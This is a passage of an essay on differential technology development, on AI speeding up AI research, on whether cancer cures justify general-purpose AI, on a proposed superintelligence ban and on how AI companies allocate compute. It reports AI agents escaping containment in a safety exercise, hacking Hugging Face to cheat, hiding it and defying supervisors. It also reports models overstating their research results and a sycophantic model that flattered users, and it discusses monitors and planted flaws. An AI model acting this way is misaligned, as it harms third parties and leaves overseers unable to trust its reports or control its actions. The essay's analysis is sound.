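- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar panels do.

Ord's version, differential progress, also includes moral and institutional improvements, which he suspects are safer to speed up than technology. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another version, d/acc, in 2023. He favours defences that individuals and small communities can use themselves, so that protection doesn't depend on giving a government or company more power.

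Some historical evidence suggests that the order of inventions is partly a matter of chance. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, European ships might not have brought such devastating epidemics to the Americas.

### Vaccines, software and mirror bacteria

Vaccine research is an obvious candidate for speeding up, but in an unexpected pandemic it is important to have vaccines within weeks. A programme to speed up protection would therefore have to pay for trial networks and spare factories as well as computing.

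Detecting pathogens may be a better investment, because it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and notice an outbreak before hospitals do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this example to show how protection can become cheaper per experiment. Sewage monitoring lowers the risk from every biological experiment under way, however many there are, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

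An AI model that finds software flaws can help both engineers who want to repair them and criminals who want to exploit them. Getting the model first benefits defenders only if they can repair their systems before others catch up. Programs whose correctness a computer has checked, as it would check a mathematical proof, are more clearly protective because they leave attackers fewer flaws to find. Substitutes matter here too, as the cryptography findings of December 2026 showed.

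AI safety research develops methods for making AI systems do what people intend and for noticing when they don't. If powerful AI is itself a danger, this research is the defence, so it has to be ready by the time such systems arrive. For example, a method for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims is useful only if developers have it before they rely on a model that might be hiding them.

Differential development can also mean choosing not to create something, such as mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses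 that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it escaped and found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in the journal Science. They included two Nobel laureates and researchers who had been working towards mirror cells. They thought nobody could build mirror bacteria for at least ten years. They asked scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

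Mirror life is easier to give up than most dangerous research. The possible harm is enormous, most of the known benefits are available without making the organism, and nobody has built a company or a career on a finished version.

### Can anyone tell protection from danger?

Nielsen is sympathetic to differential development but doubts that the categories are clear enough to guide funding. A seemingly defensive technology such as a missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Vaccines can help an aggressor who protects his own side and then releases the disease. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify superintelligence that way.

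AI safety has examples too. Researchers developed methods for training AI on human feedback partly to make systems follow people's intentions. OpenAI then used those methods to turn a hard-to-use language model into ChatGPT, which helped start the commercial race that Hassabis regrets. The research made models better behaved, but it also brought a lot of money into building stronger ones.

The mathematician John von Neumann raised a more general difficulty in 1955, arguing that technology and the science beneath it can hardly be separated. Clancy replies in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that they don't need to be completely separated. If transformative AI may arrive soon, getting protective technologies even a few years ahead could be valuable.

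This is a good reply for projects close to practical use. Nobody can confidently label a discovery in cell biology as protective or dangerous, but better masks, cleaner indoor air and faster outbreak detection have few plausible uses in an attack. The overlap is a reason to prefer applied projects with a clear protective purpose, and to be modest about steering basic research. It is also a reason to check again later, as Nielsen recommends, and to have independent people do it.

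It is also hard to predict where research will lead. Early nuclear physicists might have guessed that their work would lead to large explosives, but they could not have foreseen weapons that destroy whole cities. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues for progress on a broad front partly because nobody knows in advance which discovery will protect against a later danger. The essay assumes that a world with every possible technology would be safe, and that only some routes to it are dangerous. But if so, it is worth trying to avoid the dangerous routes whenever we can recognise them.

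Funders can recognise them without predicting every discovery. They can wait until a danger is reasonably clear and then pay for the defence before the danger arrives. Those who warned about mirror bacteria estimated that the danger was at least a decade away. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can "sometimes" foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which seems about right. When they can't, broad progress with good general defences is a sensible default.

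### Will somebody else do it anyway?

A country or company that gives up a line of research may leave it to a less careful rival. Sandberg takes this worry seriously and discusses Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that if science and technology continue, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible.

The record of past bans is mixed. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. Decades of drug prohibition have not stopped production or use. But states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and most countries banned human cloning, which few people wanted. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to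 fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and have a strong reason to.

By these standards, mirror life is a good candidate for a ban for now. Few people want it and only expert groups could make progress towards it, although that could change if AI made the work easier. Frontier AI is a less clear candidate. Training the largest models requires enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but several companies and governments badly want the results, and no single authority governs them all.

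A ban that eventually fails can still be useful if defenders gain time. Nielsen compares it to a lock that wouldn't stop a determined burglar but is still worth having. He also mentions ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. In 2018, the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to replicate, and he guesses that catching up might take well over a decade.

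The rivalry objection applies only to holding dangerous work back. A country doesn't need anyone's cooperation to build vaccine factories or repair its software, and if a rival develops a pathogen, a vaccine against it becomes more valuable. Speeding up protection is therefore the safer half of the strategy. It isn't always enough, because nobody knows how to build an adequate defence against some dangers, possibly including mirror bacteria.

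### When AI does AI research

AI research may be the science that AI speeds up most. Nearly all of it happens on computers, many experiments finish within hours or days, and the companies that build the models can use them before anyone else. An improvement in AI can also help produce the next one, which no advance in vaccine research does to the same extent. But the evidence from 2026 on how far this has gone is mixed.

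Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports from Anthropic's securities filing that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

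Google DeepMind also had AI writing most of its production code, but it reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of model capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually good result to more compute and investment. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has replaced Hassabis as head of the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

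The research group Epoch AI tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

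These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Anthropic measured how much work AI does, DeepMind's index tracks how fast the resulting models improve, and Epoch AI tested one difficult part of research. AI can write 45 times as much code without making progress 45 times as fast, because researchers still have to choose ideas and wait for experiments.

Jones's formula for the median field gives a rough idea of the limit on how much AI can speed up research. Suppose an AI company spends 40% of its research budget on people's work and the rest on compute for experiments. If AI did 26% of the people's work instantly and for free, about 90% of the budget would still go to things AI had not improved, and research would go roughly 1.25 times as fast. If AI did all of the people's work, research would go about 2.8 times as fast. The budget shares are invented,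 and the formula may not fit AI research well, partly because AI could find ways to learn more from each experiment, which would raise the limit. Even so, a modest acceleration now could be followed by a much larger one later.

Automation could undermine differential development by helping to make models more capable before it helps make them safe. Researchers can run a test to see whether a model has become better at writing code, but they have no equally reliable test for whether it would deceive its developers. AI systems usually improve fastest where they can check their answers, so capability research could speed up first, as in the fourth row of the table.

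The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test are a small example of the problem. Epoch AI could catch them because it knew what the human method achieved. If a model exaggerated how well a new safety technique worked, reviewers might have no comparable result to check the claim against.

Holding back all AI research until safety catches up would also hold back some safety work. Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study the advanced system directly, and better models can already help them look for faults in weaker ones. But a company can start building tests for automated safety research without waiting for stronger models. For example, its staff can plant a flaw in a model, such as a hidden instruction to give false answers on one subject, and check whether an AI doing safety research finds the flaw and reports it accurately. This would give safety work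 some of the quick, checkable feedback that capability research already has, though only for the kinds of flaws that people think to plant.

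## Does the promise of cures justify building general-purpose AI?

A developer could avoid many of the dangers of automated AI research by not building stronger general-purpose models. One of the most common arguments against stopping is that such models will cure cancer. If that is true, anyone who wants to slow down is in effect letting patients die. Tristan Harris, who hosts a podcast for the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, calls the promise of a cure "incredibly powerful and seductive."

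Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Cures for cancer and other major diseases would be a very great good.
2. General-purpose AI is necessary for those cures, or would bring them much sooner.
3. Having the cures, or having them sooner, is worth more than any harm general-purpose AI does.

People who cite cures to justify building general-purpose AI often credit it with the whole value of a cure, but it should get credit only for the benefits people would not have had without it.

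Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. Suppose that specialised scientific models and human researchers would find cures for half of these cases in 20 years, and that more powerful general-purpose models would do it in 15. The general-purpose route would then save five million lives a year for five years, or 25 million. That is about 0.3% of the eight billion people now alive. If this route raised the risk of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points, it would kill more people on average than it saved, even if we ignored future generations.

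Far higher risks were acceptable in Bostrom's timing model because he assumed that AI would end ageing. People who promise only a cure for cancer can't rely on his result. Even if AI prevented every death from every cause for those five years, the limit in this example would be only about 4%.

### What counts as curing cancer

Demsas (2026) explains in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that AI executives mean different things when they talk about AI curing disease. Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold that speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI tells the story of a man who had a personalised vaccine made for his dog's cancer. ChatGPT helped him find the right people and techniques but did not make the vaccine. Amodei, on Demsas's reading, is relying on recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one until the result can solve almost anything.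 Only Amodei's version needs AI far more powerful than today's.

Some epidemiologists call a cancer cured if, after five years, people who had it are statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. By that standard, finding tumours earlier would help a great deal. About 99% of women survive breast cancer for at least five years if doctors catch it before it spreads, compared with about a third if it has reached distant parts of the body. Demsas cites a trial in which single-purpose software that reads mammograms contributed to a 12% fall in cancers that appear between screenings. In 2021, about a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical or bowel cancer, and reminder letters and home testing kits would help many of them.

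Finding a cure does not ensure that patients receive it. Hepatitis C drugs cure about 95% of the people who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. If only a third of patients receive the drugs, about 32% of all patients are cured, and faster discovery would not have helped the rest.

### Does it take general-purpose AI?

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. She thinks the promise of cures from general-purpose AI seems credible because of what a different kind of AI has achieved. She told Harris that most of AI's progress in medicine comes from scientists who build a model for one problem out of carefully chosen data. Models can detect breast cancer because radiologists have labelled many mammograms. They can predict whether a new compound is toxic because chemists have large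 libraries of compounds that people have already taken. Others help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. She says start-ups and universities built these systems, not large AI companies.

Javorsky also doubts that medicine is short of intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now doubles in 73 days, yet regulators approve roughly the same number of new treatments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimates presumably reflect how much researchers publish. Her stronger evidence is that there are more trained scientists than laboratories can support, which suggests that extra researchers, human or artificial, would have to wait for the same equipment.

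People who disagree about AI in general share some of her doubts. The journalist Kelsey Piper expects AI to transform the world, but told Demsas that language models are good at tasks whose results someone can verify, which isn't possible for many tasks in cancer research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, doesn't accept everything in Javorsky's essay but agrees that the right algorithm would not be enough.

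The best evidence for building general-purpose models is that they produced the most impressive scientific results of 2026. A program trained only on geometry would probably have missed the connection to number theory that was used to disprove Erdős's conjecture. Cancer research may contain many such connections. Javorsky says biologists once thought of cancer as a single mutated cell that multiplied, and later found that it involves the immune system and the blood supply and can vary from one part of a tumour to another. She takes this complexity as a reason to doubt that a general system will find a cure, but it could equally be a reason to want a system trained on all the relevant fields.

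But oncologists would still have to test each connection on cells and patients. So the 2026 results suggest that general-purpose models may be better than specialised ones at generating ideas. They don't show that a lack of ideas is holding up cancer research.

Javorsky puts spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, 75 times the US National Cancer Institute's annual budget of $7.2 billion. That gap makes it hard to believe that anyone designed this spending around cancer. But it doesn't show that AI has taken money from cancer research, because most investors in data centres expect to profit from many other uses and would not otherwise have funded that research. It is plausible that venture capitalists have moved some money from biotechnology to AI, since Javorsky says their funding for new biotechnology is at a ten-year low.

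### "I'd Rather Risk Cancer"

Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has unusually strong personal reasons to hope that Amodei is right. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Around that time she found a mentor in Amodei, who worked in a laboratory developing early tests for cancer and shared her hope of using AI to detect it.

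In June 2026, Pierson published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic. She was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Her mother had breast cancer at 45, and one in four women with the mutation Pierson carries develops it by 40. Yet she wrote that she hoped superhuman AI would be delayed and GPT-6 would be a disappointment.

One reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it. An AI system can play unlimited games of chess against itself, but researchers may not experiment freely on cancer patients, and trials take time. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on also expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. She adds that researchers have barely begun to use the AI they have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data but now describe what they want in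 plain English. One of them had recently made a medical discovery with AI's help.

Today's general-purpose models already help cancer researchers, so the case for building stronger ones has to rest on what they would add.

Pierson's other reason is everything else such models can do. If curing cancer were their only result, she writes, she would cheer for them. She gives the example of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic at first stopped the model from answering most basic biology questions because it feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons. This temporary restriction made Fable 5 much less useful for cancer research than weaker, earlier models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, probably because of concerns about cyberattacks, and Anthropic shut it down completely. She leaves open whether the company or the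 government overreacted, but concludes that institutions are not ready for releases at this pace.

General-purpose AI can also cause harm without anyone misusing it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, according to Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone, and a model that only reads mammograms could not have carried out such an attack.

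AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) summarises Pierson's argument that AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the wider risks of rushing its development. This argument faces two serious objections.

She can make the choice in the title only for herself. She has had preventive surgery and can have regular scans. A patient whose cancer has spread, and for whom existing drugs have failed, has much more to gain from even a small chance of a sudden advance. But the executives who favour speed are also choosing for other people, including healthy ones who would rather wait, so this objection applies to both sides.

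The other objection is that doubting a forecast reduces the expected deaths from delay but doesn't eliminate them. Pierson recalls Amodei's suggestion that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%, which would save about 9.5 million lives a year. Someone who gives that a 10% chance of happening on Amodei's schedule should still count 950,000 expected deaths for each year of delay. To make up for them, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.012 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI believe a year of safety work could lower the risk by far more than that, but they need to argue for it, because it doesn't follow from doubting that a cure is near.

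### What a cure would not compensate for

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, thinks that weighing cures against risks misses what people are afraid of. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) starts from a poll in which Americans were more hostile to new data centres than to new nuclear power plants. Opponents talk about water and electricity, but she suspects that these complaints are a concrete way of expressing a vaguer fear that machines will make people unnecessary.

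Teslo's main evidence concerns work. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. In polls about how the country should respond to AI, Americans strongly prefer well-paid jobs to direct government payments. Teslo infers that people value work for status, belonging and control over their lives, as well as for money.

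If so, a cure for cancer is the wrong kind of compensation. She thinks AI companies chose it because people still know how to talk about health and comfort but have become much less sure how to talk about dignity or purpose. She considers curing disease a noble mission, but not worth "a form of permanent deprecation of most humans' existence."

That conclusion depends on a trade-off that Teslo deliberately doesn't try to establish. The surveys show that people want to keep their jobs, but nobody asked them whether they would turn down a cure to do so. Serious illness also takes away people's independence, work and plans, and death ends all of them. A patient could reasonably say that a cure would restore what Teslo wants to protect.

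Even so, she is right that counting the lives saved leaves something out. Suppose a translator loses his profession to AI, and the same technology saves his father from cancer. He may well be glad overall, but the cure hasn't given him anything useful to do or any say in what happened. Those losses would need their own remedies. Her argument also gives people who want cures a reason to prefer specialised models, since software that finds tumours doesn't threaten translators' jobs.

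### Could people have the science without the rest?

The simplest way to separate the benefits from the risks of general-purpose AI is to build more systems like AlphaFold, which lack the breadth to replace most workers or hack a company. But these systems work best where somebody has already collected good data and defined the problem. They can also be dangerous. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported that when they set their drug-design software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

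Another approach is to build AI that knows a great deal but takes little action itself. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide where to go. A tool for cancer research might list ten promising compounds with the reasons for each, and a chemist would choose which to make. An agent would order the materials, run the laboratory robots and pick the next experiment itself. More recently, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that people can get most of the benefits without combining all three.

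The usual objection to restricting AI to tools is that agents are more useful and will outcompete them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system allowed to act can also learn faster, because it can choose which information to gather. How much this matters depends on the field. If cells take seven days to respond to a drug and a chemist takes half a day to choose the next one, keeping the chemist makes each round about 7% longer. If a program can check a mathematical step in a second, waiting half a day for a person would make the work thousands of times slower. Restricting AI to tools therefore slows research least in the slow experimental sciences, where most cures have to come from.

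The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more detailed version in 2025, called Scientist AI. It would be designed to explain the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

Suppose the system gives a 60% probability to a theory on which a drug has a 90% chance of shrinking a tumour, and a 40% probability to a rival theory on which the chance is only 20%. It should answer

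0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

A less careful system might settle on the likelier theory and report 90%. Considering both theories also helps researchers choose experiments, because the most informative ones are those where the theories predict different results. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guard on other systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

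This design addresses the kind of danger in the Hugging Face incident better than misuse. A system with no goals has no reason to break out of a test, but it could still truthfully tell someone how to make a virus more contagious. A programmer could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and having another program carry out the answers. Its owner would therefore still have to control who could use it and what they could ask.

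The cryptography findings of December 2026 show how closely useful and dangerous abilities can be linked. Taking away a mathematical system's ability to act would stop it from exploiting a cryptographic weakness, but not from finding one. A system that could do any science would pose the same problem in every field, including AI research.

Sales of general-purpose models also help to pay for the next model, because customers buy access to them for writing software and office work as well as for science. A Scientist AI with equally broad knowledge might cost about as much to train and would have fewer buyers. This is a strong reason to expect companies to keep building general-purpose agents, but a weaker reason to think patients need them, because governments and charities can pay for specialised tools themselves.

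### Could a law allow one and ban the other?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). So the sponsors, at least, think the law can ban superintelligence without banning the AI that might lead to such breakthroughs.

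A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has the same aim.

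What a ban on superintelligence would cover depends on how the term is defined. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, count a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. They also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti describes the bill itself as covering AI that exceeds human ability. AI that only equals skilled people at most intellectual work would therefore fall under the summary's definition but might not fall under Cappelletti's description.

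The bill also bans AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Applying these tests to the systems discussed so far gives a rough idea of which AI the bill would ban.

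| System | As able as people across many fields? | A listed precursor trait? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | Probably not |
| Drug-design software that can also propose nerve agents | No | Possibly |
| A highly capable Scientist AI | Yes | Probably, since it could speed up AI research |
| Today's leading general-purpose models | Arguably | Yes, by the sponsors' own account |

The definitions separate legal from illegal AI by what a system can do, not by whether it is specialised or general-purpose, or whether it is a tool or an agent. A narrow chemistry program might therefore be illegal, and so could a Scientist AI good enough to transform medicine, even though it never acts on its own.

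Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities among the traits of banned systems. The ban covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying such a system, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. On that reading, a university that had downloaded a powerful general-purpose model to study tumours could be breaking the law by keeping it.

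Reason also objects that the bill would ban AI for what it could do rather than for harm it has done. That objection is less persuasive, since governments already restrict the possession of nerve agents before anybody releases them, and some harms are too large to wait for. The bill's vagueness is a bigger problem. Programmers have long used software that automatically tunes the settings of a neural network, which automates a small part of AI research without causing alarm. A court would have to decide whether the ban covered such software, and a cautious hospital might give up a useful system before it ruled.

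Better drafting could solve some of this. A law could exempt systems that are trained on one kind of scientific data and can't write general-purpose code, with separate rules for the few that might help make weapons. It could license broader systems for use in approved laboratories. Exempting a model because its owner intends to use it for medicine would not work, since the same model could also be used to write malicious software. Systems built on a general-purpose model, such as some of DeepMind's newer scientific systems, would be the hardest to classify.

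In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, and thought some Republicans might support it. Reason points out that the original bill mentions the term once and never defines it, so the narrower bill would need to define it. Such a law could regulate what people do with a model instead of banning the model. Hospitals could then keep using general-purpose AI to analyse scans, but its developer could not use it to design a successor. Inspectors would have to distinguish these uses, although both involve asking a model to write and test code that trains neural networks.

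## How do AI companies choose what their systems work on?

Until lawmakers write rules like these, AI companies mostly decide for themselves what their models work on. Usually, some people in a company choose what to reward a model for during training, others divide up the computers, and others decide on products, customers and rules of use.

### What training rewards

Developers often improve a model by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This is easiest when a computer can do the scoring. A computer can score code by running tests on it, and businesses pay well for models that write code, so companies have two reasons to train models for coding.

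Mathematical answers are also easy to check, whereas no laboratory could confirm answers about Alzheimer's disease at a comparable rate. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. DeepMind used what it learned from these systems to train Gemini, and a Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

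The choice of score matters for specialised systems too. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that DeepMind's weather forecasting team faced. If a model predicts a storm slightly to one side of where it strikes, simple scoring penalises it twice, once for the storm that never came and once for the one it missed. A model can score better by predicting rain across a whole region, but that is little help to anyone deciding whether to evacuate a town. The team started with a few variables, such as surface temperature, and later judged the model on more than 1,300 measures.

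Customers influence how general-purpose models are scored in training. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Because people like being told they are right, training on their ratings can make a model less likely to tell a scientist that a hypothesis is wrong.

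### Who gets the computers

On a podcast in October 2025, Greg Brockman described how OpenAI allocated its compute, a process he called "pain and suffering." Chief executive Sam Altman and the head of the applications business split it between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research portion among their teams.

Most of this research is about AI itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Anthropic has similar priorities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed in October to list its shares on the stock market, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of the company's business plan is AI that improves AI. An AI company can therefore have a large research budget and spend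 very little of it on cancer or batteries.

Research can also lose compute when customer demand rises. Altman told Bloomberg that so many people used ChatGPT's new image generator in 2025 that OpenAI took compute from its researchers to keep the service running.

Google made a more lasting change. It had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT but had no comparable product when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that they would share papers only after the company had turned the work into products, The Washington Post reported that May. In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge of building what became Gemini. By 2025 the merged laboratory was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, according to the Financial Times. Hassabis has said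 he would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for longer. DeepMind still does science, and has since released models of the human genome and the Earth's surface, but its scientists now work in a company whose most urgent project is commercial.

### Cancer or tutoring

In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman is unusually direct about the choice. He writes that ten gigawatts of compute might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) If compute is short, he says, somebody will have to choose between them, but "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He wants OpenAI to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, which would add ten gigawatts in ten weeks.

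Building more computing capacity removes the need to choose between uses only if capacity grows faster than demand. A week after the essay, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Altman soon wrote that people were generating far more video than the company had expected, much of it for very small audiences, and that OpenAI would somehow have to make money from it.

The two projects in Altman's essay need compute for different lengths of time. Researchers need it until they find a cure, whereas students need a tutor every school day. A company could do the research first and then give the same machines to schools, or start with the schools if it thought a cure was unlikely. Altman does not discuss the order or who should set it.

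In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes that the company aims to add capacity "against credible demand". She lists revenue, customers' commitments, usage growth and technical progress among the evidence it uses. If a software company offered $10 million for scarce capacity and a malaria laboratory could pay only $1 million, commercial evidence would favour the software company, even if the laboratory would do far more good.

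### DeepMind's tests for a scientific problem

DeepMind's science team chooses problems more deliberately. It asks whether a problem is important enough to justify a large investment and whether AI is suited to it, and it prefers Hassabis's root nodes. According to Griffin and colleagues, the team puts a problem aside if the data or tools are not ready. Hassabis first heard about protein folding from a fellow student, many years before DeepMind could attempt it. The team's work on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor became possible when a Swiss university built a fast, accurate simulator and a suitable training method appeared at about the same time.

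The problem also has to be the right size. It should allow partial successes, because a team that sees no results can't tell whether it is getting closer to a solution.

Kohli said in an interview that the team also looks for problems that scientists expect to take another five to ten years but that it thinks it could solve in two to five. This is a good rule because it counts only the time DeepMind saves. But it works best for problems that many people are already trying to solve. If only a handful of scientists study a disease, there may be no estimate of how long a solution would take without DeepMind.

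None of these tests compares problems by how many people would benefit or how badly off they are, though Kohli does count social impact alongside scientific and commercial impact. His example of commercial impact is AlphaEvolve, a coding system that found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres and saved about 0.7% of the company's compute. Google can use the saved compute for anything, though some of it may help scientists.

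### Who may use the models, and for what

OpenAI says it wants users to choose what its AI works on. Its *Built for broad benefit* describes how the company began with research, became a product company and now wants to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" to use however they like. This is appealing because the more than a billion people who use OpenAI's models know their own problems better than its executives do. But the company still decides what the models are good at, what they cost and what they refuse to do.

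Refusals matter a great deal in biology and security. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply to use Mythos 5.2. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards in those two fields.

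This is a sensible compromise, especially after the restrictions on Fable 5 that frustrated cancer researchers in June, but it means that some research now needs Anthropic's approval. A university hospital can prove its good intentions more easily than a two-person start-up. Some laboratories cannot apply, because since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to sell to companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other places it does not serve.

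Usage rules can restrict science for commercial reasons as well as for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to develop biological or chemical weapons, and few researchers would object. DeepMind's terms limit AlphaFold 3 to non-commercial use and forbid anyone to train a similar system on its predictions, so a chemist building a free alternative would need other data. Companies can change such rules, as Google did with its weapons pledge, and large customers such as armed forces can negotiate their own.

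### What people use the models for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, used software to sort messages from people's personal accounts by topic. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. About 10% of the messages in the sample were requests for tutoring or teaching, 4.2% concerned programming, 3% were mathematical calculations and 0.4% were data analysis. So people were already using ChatGPT for a good deal of tutoring when Altman wrote his essay. The study had no separate category for scientific research.

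Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 put scientific tasks at 7.2% of conversations with Claude, up from 6.3% about eight months earlier. Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, made up 36%.

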